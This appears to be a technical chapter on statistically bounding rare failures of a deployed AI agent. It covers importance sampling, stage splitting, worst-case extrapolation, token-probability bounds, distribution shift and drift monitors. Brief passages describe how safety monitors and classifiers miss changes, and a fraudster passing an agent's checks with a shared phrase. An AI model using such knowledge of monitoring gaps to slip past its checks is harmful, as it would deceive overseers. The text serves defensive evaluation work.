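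False alarms cause trouble too. An AI model that scores the results and wrongly flags 1% of safe tasks would produce about 300 false alarms in 30,000 tasks. Someone would have to check them all, and a tired reviewer might dismiss a real failure. The automated evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry test of how well models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, still makes more errors than its developers want. Partly for this reason, they withhold each system's results for individual types of hazard, since any margin of error they published would reflect only sampling variation.

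### The limits described in 1993

Two papers published in 1993 showed the limits of this kind of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that must have no more than a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would wait an average of about 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish such reliability.

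They allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but that testers can run quickly, because the number of inputs matters more than the number of hours. If each test input takes a tenth of a second, the test would take 1.1 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second in service, but 16 days for one that receives a single input a month.

The operator's agent is much closer to the exception, because its required failure rate is per task and engineers can run many copies at once. At three minutes a task, 299,600 tasks take about 15,000 hours, or roughly six days on 100 copies. Copying an AI agent is cheap, whereas Butler and Finelli thought fault-tolerant systems were so expensive that engineers would rarely be able to test more than ten copies.

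They also examined an apparent way around the limit, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If each version fails independently once in 10,000 hours, the calculated rate for the whole system is about 3 failures in 100 million hours. But if two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will most likely show no joint failures, and the engineers may believe the much lower figure. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. An operator that uses a second AI model to check its agent should test the two together, because they may also fail together, especially if they had similar training.

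Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what a run without failures promises about the future. They start with an observer who has no useful prior knowledge, which their formula represents by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After a failure-free period t₀, this observer's probability that the system will last a further period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure give only an even chance of another thousand without one. For the operator, 30,000 clean tasks give an even chance that the next 30,000 will be clean, and about a 3% chance that a whole month will be. By the same calculation, the chance of more than ten serious failures in the first month is about 72%.

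This result is too pessimistic if there is good evidence about the agent's design, because treating every failure rate as equally likely gives very little weight to tiny ones. But anyone who wants a more optimistic result has to justify a prior that gives them more weight. Littlewood and Strigini argue that very high confidence has to come mostly from prior belief. For example, an observer who tests a system for only a thousand hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure must already have more or less believed that it would run that long.

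In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after some 20 years and confirmed their main conclusion that there are limits to what anyone can credibly claim about a system before using it. Faster and cheaper computers had made very large simulated tests possible, so doubts about the testing equipment and the scoring had become more important. They also explained that other writers had often misread them as setting a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, when they had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

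Daniels and Tudor object to the whole approach because the calculations assume that the probability of failure is the same on every run, which they argue is usually false for software. Their example is a program that works 65,535 times and then fails because a counter overflows. Another program might run for almost four years and then crash on 29 February.

Random sampling is a partial answer. It makes the choice of task random even if the software is predictable, and AI agents' answers usually vary anyway. But the sample covers only the conditions the operator includes. If the operator runs all 30,000 tasks in one week, it learns nothing about how the agent performs at the end of the financial year, so it should vary the dates in its test accounts.

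Daniels and Tudor also warn that running a million copies of a program for an hour each does not show what happens in the second hour. The operator's engineers reset the agent's memory after every test task to keep the trials independent. If the agent keeps its memory between tasks in service, the engineers have tested only the first task after a reset.

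## Estimating failures too rare for direct testing

To show directly that its agent fails on at most 1 task in 100,000, the operator needs about 299,600 tasks without a failure. Showing a failure rate of at most 1 in a billion would cost about $300 million. Engineers and physicists have long measured rare events with far fewer trials, and researchers are now adapting their methods to language models.

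Some of these methods give a *guaranteed bound*. If its assumptions hold, the bound is either never wrong or wrong at most a stated proportion of the time. Others give only an *estimate*, which may be very accurate but can also be far too low without any sign of this in the results. Anyone writing a safety case has to state which of the two they are using.

### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, testers draw cases from a distribution in which failures are common and then correct for having done so. Let P(z) be the probability of case z in real use and Q(z) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate from N test cases is

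(1/N) × Σ f(zᵢ) × P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ),

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/Q is the case's *weight*. A case that is 500 times as common in the test as in real use counts for 1/500.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 real tasks requires the agent to merge two accounts under the same name, and the agent destroys a record in 1% of those merges and never otherwise, so its failure rate is 1 in 100,000. An ordinary sample of 30,000 tasks would include about thirty such merges and probably no failures. If the operator makes half of its 30,000 test tasks same-name merges, each merge has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The operator should see about 150 failures, and the estimate is 150 × 0.002 / 30,000, which is 1 in 100,000. The standard error is about 8% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would take about 15 million tasks to be as precise.

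Suppose the agent also fails on 1 in 20,000 of its other tasks, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true failure rate is then about 6 in 100,000, or sixty serious failures a month. The 15,000 other tasks in the test have a 47% chance of including none of these failures. If they include none, the operator will still report a rate of about 1 in 100,000, with the same small standard error. If they include one, that single failure has a weight of almost 2 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 13,000.

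The formula's estimate is right on average if every case that can fail has some chance of being drawn, but the estimate from a single test can still be wrong. The operator could get a guarantee by bounding the failure rate of each group separately. However, because it concentrated on merges, it has learned a lot about them but less about the other tasks. If none of the 15,000 other tasks fails, they support a bound of only 1 in 5,000, which is weaker than the 1 in 10,000 from the original test.

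In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to school mathematics problems that models almost always get right. ("Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or the operator's 1 in 100,000.) They turned each problem into a template with about 100,000 variants and found that the failures clustered. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. To find such clusters automatically, they started with uniform sampling and, over ten rounds, shifted it towards the names and numbers that appeared in failures. They then mixed some of the original distribution back in, which stops any importance weight from becoming very large.

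The experiments used up to a million evaluations per case. In the best case, importance sampling needed 156 times fewer evaluations than uniform sampling for the same precision. For every other combination of model and template, the reduction was at most about 17-fold, and a few showed none. The best case was a system that takes a majority vote of sixteen answers. When the vote was over four answers, the same model showed almost no reduction on the same template. Voting removes random mistakes and leaves systematic ones, which are easier to target, so an operator whose agent acts on a single answer should expect a smaller reduction.

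The error rates that Kim and colleagues measured most precisely were around 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, well above the 1 in 100,000 that five nines allows. When a model made no errors, they used an exact binomial upper bound on its error rate, which is about 1 in 190,000 after a million evaluations. They also checked that their confidence intervals contained the correct error rate about as often as they should. That check needed a reference value from much heavier sampling, which nobody has for a failure that has never occurred.

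Importance sampling can also target the randomness in a model's output. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and trains an altered copy of the model to produce the unwanted output more often. Outputs are sampled from the copy, and each is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This weight is the product of one ratio per token (a word or part of a word), so small differences between the models compound over a long output. The training therefore penalises the copy for drifting too far from the original.

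They tested this on more than 300 events as rare as 1 in a billion. Most were simple, such as whether a particular token appears somewhere in a short text, so that they could work out the true probability another way. For single-token events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small, old model, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. If the estimate is 1 in a billion, the true probability might therefore be 1 in 60 million. This is accurate enough to tell a rare problem from a very rare one, but not to show that a system meets a threshold.

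The training needs some signal of progress towards the failure, and the choice of signal can hide failures. If the operator rewarded the copy for issuing the delete command, the copy would delete plenty of records but might seldom destroy one through a bad merge. With those failures missing from the sample, its weights would look stable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that observed weights cannot guarantee that the sample covers failures nobody has observed. Their method also requires access to the model's parameters, which an operator that rents its model from a supplier won't have.

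### Splitting a failure into stages

If a failure can only happen in stages, its probability is a product:

P(failure) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose the agent destroys a record only if it mistakes two customers for one (2% of tasks), then decides to delete the "duplicate" (2.5% of those), then ignores a warning (2% of those). The failure rate is the product of these, 1 in 100,000 tasks. With 2,000 runs from the start of each stage, the operator would see about 40, 50 and 40 occurrences, and could estimate the failure rate with a relative standard error of about 26%. With the same 6,000 runs from the beginning of the task, the operator would most likely see no failures. Estimating each stage separately in this way is called *multilevel splitting*, which physicists developed for simulating particles.

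The second-stage runs have to start from situations in which the agent really did confuse two customers. If engineers write those situations by hand, the confusions may be easier to notice than real ones, which would make the product of the stage probabilities too low. That product also leaves out any route to the failure that skips a stage.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's own partly written answers instead of handmade situations. They generate many answers at once, pause at intervals, and group the unfinished answers by how likely they look to end in failure. They then copy answers in groups that have few and drop some from groups that have many, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The unaltered model writes all the text, and the estimated failure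 rate is right on average however they form the groups.

The grouping does affect how much the estimate varies between runs. In a test on toxic stories with a true probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best grouping was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score of the unfinished story was less than half as efficient, probably because the first few words of a story are a poor guide to how it ends. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation across runs was larger than the probability itself, so a single run can be badly wrong even though the estimator is right on average.

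Weighted ensemble sampling stays more accurate when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event about six times as common, and re-scored the same stories. Most versions of their method estimated the new probability to within about 2%, while two methods that had aimed their samples at the old definition gave estimates about 60% too low. This matters if an operator decides after testing that sending one customer's bank statement to another is also a serious failure.

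### Clean runs at every milestone

A product of stages can give a guaranteed bound even if no stage was ever passed. The limits of 169 and 10 attempts that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derived from ten failed runs at each of four milestones are bounds of this kind. They follow from the chance of such a record. If the milestones' success probabilities are p₁ to p₄, that chance is

((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄))^10.

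At 97.5% confidence, testers can rule out any combination of the four probabilities that would make the observed test results less than 2.5% likely. Among the remaining combinations, the chance of passing all four in a row is greatest, at about 1 in 16,600, when the probabilities are equal at about 8.8% each.

If every failure erases the agent's progress, the four successes in a row can end at B − 3 different points in B attempts, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3)/16,600. This gives the limit of 169 attempts for a 1% chance, which a computer-assisted proof raises to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10 because ten attempts already contain 210 ways to choose four successes. (An attempt here is one try at one milestone, not at the whole task.)

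The gap in required testing grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a fraudster has to talk the operator's agent through four checks to take over an account. To certify that the chance of a takeover is at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 clean runs if every refusal sends the fraudster back to the first check, and about 16 million if refusals erase no progress. Making the fraudster start again after every refusal would strengthen the safety case more than any affordable amount of extra testing.

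This guarantee holds only if no attempt is more likely to succeed in use than in the test, whatever came before it, and the test cannot check that condition. Suppose fraudsters face four checks, and 1% of them know a phrase that gets them past every check, while the rest never pass any. Each check, tested separately, lets through 1% of fraudsters. Multiplying the four rates gives a 1 in 100 million chance of passing all four, but the true chance is 1 in 100. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that estimates based on milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

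### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A test with no failures treats every task alike, although the agent may have come much closer to failing on some than on others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that a model will produce the unwanted behaviour for each query in a sample. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the probability for the worst query in a much larger deployment.

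Their forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Let q(n) be the probability for the worst query that one would expect among n. For large n they assume a power law,

−log q(n) ≈ C × n^(−a),

and fit it to the ten highest probabilities in the sample.

In a simple two-point version, suppose the operator measures the probability of misbehavior on each of 1,000 queries. The tenth-highest probability, which represents the worst query in 100, is 1 in 10⁸. The highest, which represents the worst in 1,000, is 1 in 10⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and under the power law it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries. At 1,000,000 queries it is about 2.5, so the operator should expect the agent to misbehave on the worst query about 1 time in 340. An ordinary test of the original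 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures.

The forecast depends heavily on the highest probability in the sample. If that had been 2 in a million instead of 1, the forecast would be 1 in 115. Jones and colleagues accept that results depend on which queries are sampled, and that the sample may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves. If one customer in 200,000 writes in a way that reliably confuses the agent, a sample of 1,000 queries will probably not include one, and the curve will not show the problem. A favorable forecast is therefore only a weak reason to go ahead with a release, though an unfavorable one is a good reason to delay it.

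### Estimates from inside the model

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines a general version of the problem, called *low probability estimation*. The task is to estimate how likely a model is to produce a particular kind of output, given an exact description of its inputs, when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. The paper compares two methods on small language models. Importance sampling was used with a search for inputs that trigger the output. *Activation extrapolation* fits a probability distribution to the numbers the model computes internally on ordinary inputs, then uses it to estimate how often those numbers would reach values that produce the rare output. Both methods outperformed ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation.

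Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the ranking depends on how one scores the errors. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. The usual scoring rules cannot handle a zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu's scoring rule penalises an estimate p of a true probability q by

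∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α sets how heavily low estimates are penalized relative to high ones. At α = 1.5, the two penalties are about equal. At α = 2, an estimate ten times too low is penalized nearly five times as heavily as one ten times too high.

They also built a new estimator that applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal activations. It raises a threshold in steps towards the values that would produce the rare output, then multiplies together the proportions of samples that pass each step. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, it did better than the best older method on two of three models and about the same on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate. An operator deciding whether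 to release an agent has more to lose from an underestimate, so may reasonably prefer the older method even though it is less accurate.

None of this is ready to support a safety case. The models tested had one to four layers, the inputs were strings of unrelated tokens, and the rare event was a single next token. The sampler can also find internal states that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as risk estimation rather than certification.

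### Bounds from token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in an answer gives the exact probability of that answer. Adding up the probabilities of a few different harmful answers to a prompt therefore gives a lower bound on the chance that the model responds to that prompt harmfully. This bound is guaranteed and needs no confidence level, because it involves no random sampling.

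In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful answers by following the model's internal signs of harmfulness. They asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive, and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. At one setting, they used their search to prove that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 6 in 10 million. The upper limit, a Clopper-Pearson bound of about 5%, still came from ordinary sampling. The true probability could lie anywhere between these limits, so the result shows that harmful answers are possible but not that they are rare.

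An upper bound that is also certain has to account for the harmless answers too. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores the tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished branch, and sorts the finished answers into acceptable and unacceptable. Suppose the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 99.2% and the unacceptable ones 0.3%. The remaining 0.5% is unexplored, so the chance of an unacceptable answer is between 0.3% and 0.8%. The bounds are valid whenever the search stops.

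Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models of up to 70 billion parameters for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text. Their method proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method with the same budget. Proving a prompt safe to the operator's standard is much harder, because the unexplored part would have to shrink below 1 in 100,000 and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Such a proof is most likely to be practical when the dangerous choice is short, such as which command to issue.

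Both methods cover one exact prompt, one sampling setting and one automatic judge of harm. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random, bound the risk of each one, and compute an ordinary confidence interval for the proportion that are risky. An agent's behaviour also depends on what customers write next and what the database returns, which the model's token probabilities don't include.

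A lower bound on the failure rate can still refute a safety case. Suppose a button in the operator's app always sends the agent the same request, which makes up 5% of its tasks, and a search proves that the agent responds to it with a harmful action at least 1 time in 1,000. The agent's overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 20,000, five times the tolerable rate, no matter how many tests it has passed.

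### What the safety case may claim

| Method | Kind of result | What the author may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Estimate | The approximate rate of the kinds of failure that the test targeted |
| Splitting, with every stage observed | Estimate | The approximate rate of failures that pass through the named stages |
| Clean runs at every milestone | Guaranteed upper bound, if success is never likelier in use than in the test | The chance of completing the task within a stated number of attempts, under a stated rule for lost progress |
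| Extrapolation from the worst cases | Estimate | A forecast of how bad the worst query will be at a stated scale |
| Estimates from activations | Estimate | A reason to investigate a particular output |
| Token probabilities | Guaranteed lower bound, and sometimes an upper one | The least, and sometimes the greatest, chance of harm on one exact prompt |

The operator still has no evidence for the step from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and an estimate alone cannot provide it. If importance sampling puts the rate for same-name merges at 1 in a million, the operator can report that figure beside the 1 in 10,000 from direct testing, but can't use it in place of that result, because the direct test also covers failures that nobody thought to target.

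High estimates deserve more trust than low ones when they rest on many failures that testers saw. If the operator finds 150 destroyed records among same-name merges, it has a real problem even if its weights are somewhat wrong. It also knows where the problem is and could send those merges to a member of staff. Same-name merges make up only about 1,000 of its 1,000,000 tasks a month, so this would add little work.

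## When the cases met in use differ from the test cases

Suppose the operator drew its 30,000 test tasks from private customers, and only 1 in a million of those customers' tasks came from a login shared by two people. The operator then opened the service to small businesses, and shared logins rose to 30% of all tasks. An agent that deletes a record whenever it handles a task from a shared login would have had a 97% chance of passing the test, but would now cause 300,000 serious failures a month.

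*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes the general form of this problem. However low a bound we get from a test with no failures, the system may fail on cases that are very rare in the test but make up most of actual use, so the failure rate in use could be close to 100%. The test puts no limit on that rate without an assumption linking the test cases to those met in use.

Drawing the test tasks at random from real ones makes the test and deployment distributions the same. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, note that IEC 61508 allows its test figures to be used only when the two distributions match. Many developers can't sample real tasks before release, so they need a weaker assumption that they can defend.

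### Limits on how far the cases can differ

One such assumption is that no case is more than W times as common in use as in the test. Let pᵢ be the probability of case i in use, qᵢ its probability in the test, and fᵢ the chance that the agent fails on it. Then

failure rate in use = Σ pᵢfᵢ ≤ W × Σ qᵢfᵢ = W × failure rate in the test,

so the upper confidence bound is multiplied by W. With W at 4, the operator's bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, or 400 serious failures a month. To support 1 in 100,000 in use, it would need about 1.2 million clean tasks. The true rate reaches this bound only if all the failures are in the cases that the test under-represents most, but a clean test gives no clue about where the failures are. (The formula also assumes that the agent treats a case the same way in the test and in use, which may not hold if it can tell the two apart.)

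W is easiest to defend when it follows from how the operator built the test. Suppose a privacy rule allows the operator to copy only a random quarter of its business customers' tasks into the test, but all of its other customers' tasks. Business tasks are then at most four times as common in use as in the test. Nobody could work out W by comparing messages one at a time, because almost every message customers write is unique.

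The assumption fails completely for cases that the test could not have included. If these make up a share u of real use, the best the operator can claim is

failure rate in use ≤ u + W × (bound from the test).

When u is 1%, the bound is above 1% however long the test was, because the agent might fail on every one of the 10,000 untested tasks that arrive each month. An agent with a clean record on the other 99% of tasks probably would not fail on all of these, but the reason for believing so has to come from outside the test.

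More testing from the same source does not close a coverage gap. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000, the operator would have to reduce the untested share to less than ten tasks a month. It could do this with software that passes the agent only the kinds of request that were in the test and sends the rest to staff. The operator would then be relying on a claim about its own software, which engineers can check, instead of a claim about what customers will do. But the software has to recognise unfamiliar requests, and a request may look familiar yet differ from the tested ones in a way that affects how the agent performs.

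### Reweighting by class

If the operator knows roughly which tasks its customers send, it can do better than a single W by sorting the tasks into classes, testing each class, and weighting each result by how common that class is in use.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives an example of a system that recognises 95% of cat pictures and 85% of dog pictures, and whose supplier has promised 90% accuracy in Germany. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, while one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the system's accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the cat and dog results to match Germany's mix. Without that step, only the first tester would have passed the system.

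A clean test has no failures to reweight, so the operator has to reweight the bound. Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how to do this for nuclear protection systems, whose classes are the kinds of incident that should shut down the reactor. If the operator ran nᵢ tasks in class i, the chance of a clean record is about

e^(−Σ nᵢfᵢ),

where fᵢ is now the failure rate of the class. At 95% confidence, the operator can rule out any set of failure rates that would have produced more than about three failures in the test on average. The worst set that remains puts all three expected failures in the class with the most real use per test task. The bound is therefore about

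3 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ.

The table applies this to the operator's test, with merges at 2% of the test and 10% of use.

| Class | Test tasks | Share of test | Share of use | Bound if every failure is in this class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address changes | 18,000 | 60% | 50% | 1 in 12,000 |
| Refunds | 11,400 | 38% | 40% | 1 in 9,500 |
| Merges | 600 | 2% | 10% | 1 in 2,000 |

The operator should use the worst row, 1 in 2,000, and does not have to add the rows together. Merges are five times as common in use as in the test, so a W of 5 gives the same bound. The table also shows how to fix the problem with little extra testing. If the operator ran 2,400 more clean merges, for a total of 3,000, refunds would become the worst class and the bound would improve to 1 in 9,500. Running 2,400 more address changes instead would not improve the bound.

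The operator could stop relying on the mix of tasks. If it ran 299,600 tasks in each of the three classes without a failure, it could support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 for any mixture of them. At ten cents a task, this would cost about $90,000, three times as much as a single test of that size. With fifty classes, it would cost about $1.5 million.

All of this assumes that each class has the same failure rate in use as in the test. If the 600 test merges were obvious duplicates, but real merges include records for a father and son with the same name and address, then test and use also differ within the class, and the class average hides the difference. Dividing merges into easy and hard ones would help, but each new class needs its own tests, and somebody has to think of the division first.

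An older method defines the classes by the program's code. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) rescaled a reliability bound according to how often each segment of a program runs, and in some cases found a bound that holds however the program's use changes. The operator could apply this method to the ordinary software that carries out merges and refunds. It would be of little use for the language model, which runs much the same code whatever the customer asks for.

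### When the class frequencies are uncertain

The operator has to estimate the share of each class, and a small error matters most for a class that the test hardly covered. If the true share of a class could exceed its share of the test by Δ, Bishop and Povyakalo show that the bound could grow by a factor of

1 + Δ / (share of the test).

Suppose engineers believe that an incident makes up 1 in a million demands and test it in that proportion. If the true proportion is 1 in 10,000, their bound on the probability of failure could be about a hundred times too low.

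In one worked example, 3,000 tests without a failure, spread across five classes of cases, support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. Only six of those tests came from the rarest class. If that class were ten percentage points more common in use than expected, the bound would rise to about 1 in 25. With 300 more tests in that class, a ten-point shift could still raise the bound by a factor of 2.3, because another class would then be the weak point. Adding 300 tests to every class, which increases the total by 50%, would keep the bound at 1 in 1,000 whichever class became ten points more common.

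Very rare classes take fewer tests to protect. For a system with fifty such classes, Bishop and Povyakalo suggest at least five tests of each, which adds at most 250 to the 4,600 tests needed to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. This is enough as long as each of those classes stays below about 0.1% of use.

The operator can estimate each class's share of use by sorting a random sample of recent requests. If 100 out of 1,000 are merges, then merges make up at most about 12% of use, at 97.5% confidence. Computing the test bound at 97.5% as well keeps the total chance of error to at most 5% and gives a combined bound of about 1 in 1,350. Uncertainty about the shares of refunds and address changes doesn't matter here, because merges would still be the worst class even if either of the others made up all of use.

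### How far benchmarks are from real use

An operator with its own customer records can at least estimate these shares, but developers who test a general-purpose model on public benchmarks usually have much less information on which to base an estimate.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity by the words in each prompt and by its meaning, as represented by a neural network. On both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from real use, so agreement between them is not evidence that both represent real use.

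The study compares benchmarks of harmful prompts only with ordinary use, which they were never meant to resemble. The benchmarks might still resemble what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Similarity scores also can't supply a value for W, which is a ratio of probabilities. Two prompts with very different wording may test the same weakness. The study is good evidence that a developer can't simply assume a benchmark represents use, but it doesn't show how much higher or lower the failure rate in use would be.

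For some systems, there may be no deployment distribution that anyone can justify. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a developer can always define a probability distribution over every possible conversation, but that defining one is no reason to think future conversations will follow it. What a user types next depends on the user's choices, the model's last answer, the interface and the wider workflow. Past conversations don't reveal the process that produces each new message. If the developer can't justify the assumptions connecting its test data with future use, an average benchmark score doesn't guarantee how the system will perform in use.

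Mukundan and colleagues accept that if a workflow is bounded, it may be possible to defend a model of how the system will be used. They want regulators to require explicit limits on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, along with evidence that the tests match those limits. Outside such limits, they think testing particular scenarios can support narrower claims.

The operator's agent has a fixed set of commands, so it is closer to a bounded workflow than a chatbot is, but its customers can still write whatever they like. If the operator builds test tasks by replaying old conversations, the customers' later messages will be replies to a human clerk, and they might have been quite different if the agent had been answering. A pilot would avoid this problem by having the agent talk to real customers. Staff would approve each deletion before it happened, and the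 operator would count the deletions they stopped.

The pilot also shows a limit to the argument. The operator can draw a random sample from live traffic without a mathematical model of it, just as a pollster can sample voters without a theory of how people vote. The sample is enough for conversations that have already happened, but the operator still has to assume that next month's will be similar.

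### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the conditions of use. It takes two forms, which need different remedies. The mix of cases may change, as when more customers ask for refunds after Christmas, or the right answer to a case may change. Suppose a new law requires the operator to keep the records of closed accounts for seven years. Customers send the same mix of requests as before, but a deletion that was correct during the test is now a serious failure. Reweighting can't fix this, because it changes only how much each test result counts, and the results themselves are out of date.

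In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both forms on software that sorts requests to a virtual assistant. The software acts only when it is confident enough, and the target was for at least 90% of its actions to be correct. When requests it was not built to handle rose to 30% of traffic, only 75% of its actions were correct. Reweighting with the exact frequencies raised this to 93.5%, but the software then acted on fewer than half of all requests. With estimated frequencies, it acted on 69% of requests but missed the target, with 87% of its actions correct.

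Priye and colleagues then kept the requests the same but turned some of the software's confident, correct decisions into errors. With a 5% change, freshly labelled data restored accuracy to 91%, but the software acted on only about half the requests. With a 10% change, no threshold could meet the target, so the software stopped acting.

They also tried to detect such changes as they happened, by labelling 5% of the traffic and checking for an alarm at 40 points. Within 2,000 probes, their monitor detected a 2.5% change in the right answers only 11.3% of the time. A change of that size would cause 25,000 serious failures a month for the operator.

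The operator wants to notice far smaller changes. Suppose its failure rate doubles from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, and staff check a random 5% of tasks. On average, they would find one serious failure a month instead of one every two months. If they raise the alarm at three failures in a month, which keeps false alarms to about 1% of months, they have an 8% chance of catching the change in a given month. If software checked every task and raised the alarm at 16 failures in a month, it would catch the change in about 84% of months, with false alarms in about 5%. By then, however, the records would be gone. Such monitoring limits how long a problem lasts, but can't support a claim that the problem will not occur.

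### Warnings that don't need failures

Because failures are rare, most monitors track changes in the inputs or the system's outputs, which are available for every task and don't need to be labeled.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor of this kind on four programs that score prompts for harmfulness. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier set. It detected 86.8% of the changes Leong introduced, after an average of about 40 prompts when comparing the latest 100 scores. But most of these changes were switches from harmless prompts to mainly harmful ones, which are much easier to detect than subtle changes in ordinary traffic. A detection also shows only that the scores changed, which can happen without the program becoming less accurate. False alarms were 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic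 like that of a real service unless Leong recalibrated the monitor.

Leong also tried reweighting old data to match the new data, using weights from a statistical model trained to tell the two sets apart. For three of the four programs, the model separated them perfectly, so no old example counted as relevant and all received the same minimum weight. The reweighting then had no effect, and it produced no error message. Simplifying the data first helped with one type of change, but Leong did not test it on the others. An operator that estimates weights this way should inspect them before relying on the result.

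Counting how often a model chooses each option is simpler and may work better. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a support ticket. Its monitor compared how often the model chose each option in the last 50 decisions with how often it normally did. This caught 95% to 99% of changes in how often each option was correct. Monitors based on the model's confidence or its internal representation of the text had missed these changes.

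The models in that study could also decline to answer, using a threshold certified to keep errors below 10% of the answers given. Under changed conditions, the best version still exceeded 10% in three to five of 27 tests. The certificate has 90% confidence, so even under unchanged conditions, up to about three tests would be expected to exceed 10% on average. Simpler rules exceeded 10% in up to 15 tests. Saeed and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible for a kind of change that the calibration data did not include.

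The operator can count merges exactly, because each one ends in a merge command. It can also cap them at 12% of the day's tasks and send any beyond that to staff, so that the assumption about merges no longer depends on what customers do. The cap doesn't help if the right answers change, so the operator also needs a rule to review how it defined and scored a serious failure whenever the law or company policy changes.

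### Updating the test to follow use

Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020) propose a more active response in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*. The manufacturer of a self-driving car collects data from its whole fleet, updates its estimate of how common each class of driving situation is, and recalculates the risk. If the risk exceeds its limit, engineers run more tests in the classes that contribute most to it. The researchers tried this method on driving data from two cities.

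For a class with t clean tests, they estimate the failure rate as 1/(t + 2), and then weight the classes by their share of use. If the operator has 3,000 clean merges, its estimated failure rate across all tasks is about 1 in 10,400. If merges then rise from 10% to 20% of use and address changes fall by the same amount, the estimate rises to about 1 in 8,100. About 2,100 more clean merges would bring it back to 1 in 10,400. These estimates are averages that assume every failure rate is equally likely before testing, and they are lower than a 95% confidence bound.

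Their way of updating adds new observations to all the old ones, so a long history makes it slow to reflect changes. If merges were 10% of tasks for eleven months and 20% in the twelfth, the updated share would still be under 11%. The operator would do better to use only recent months, or the highest share in any of them.

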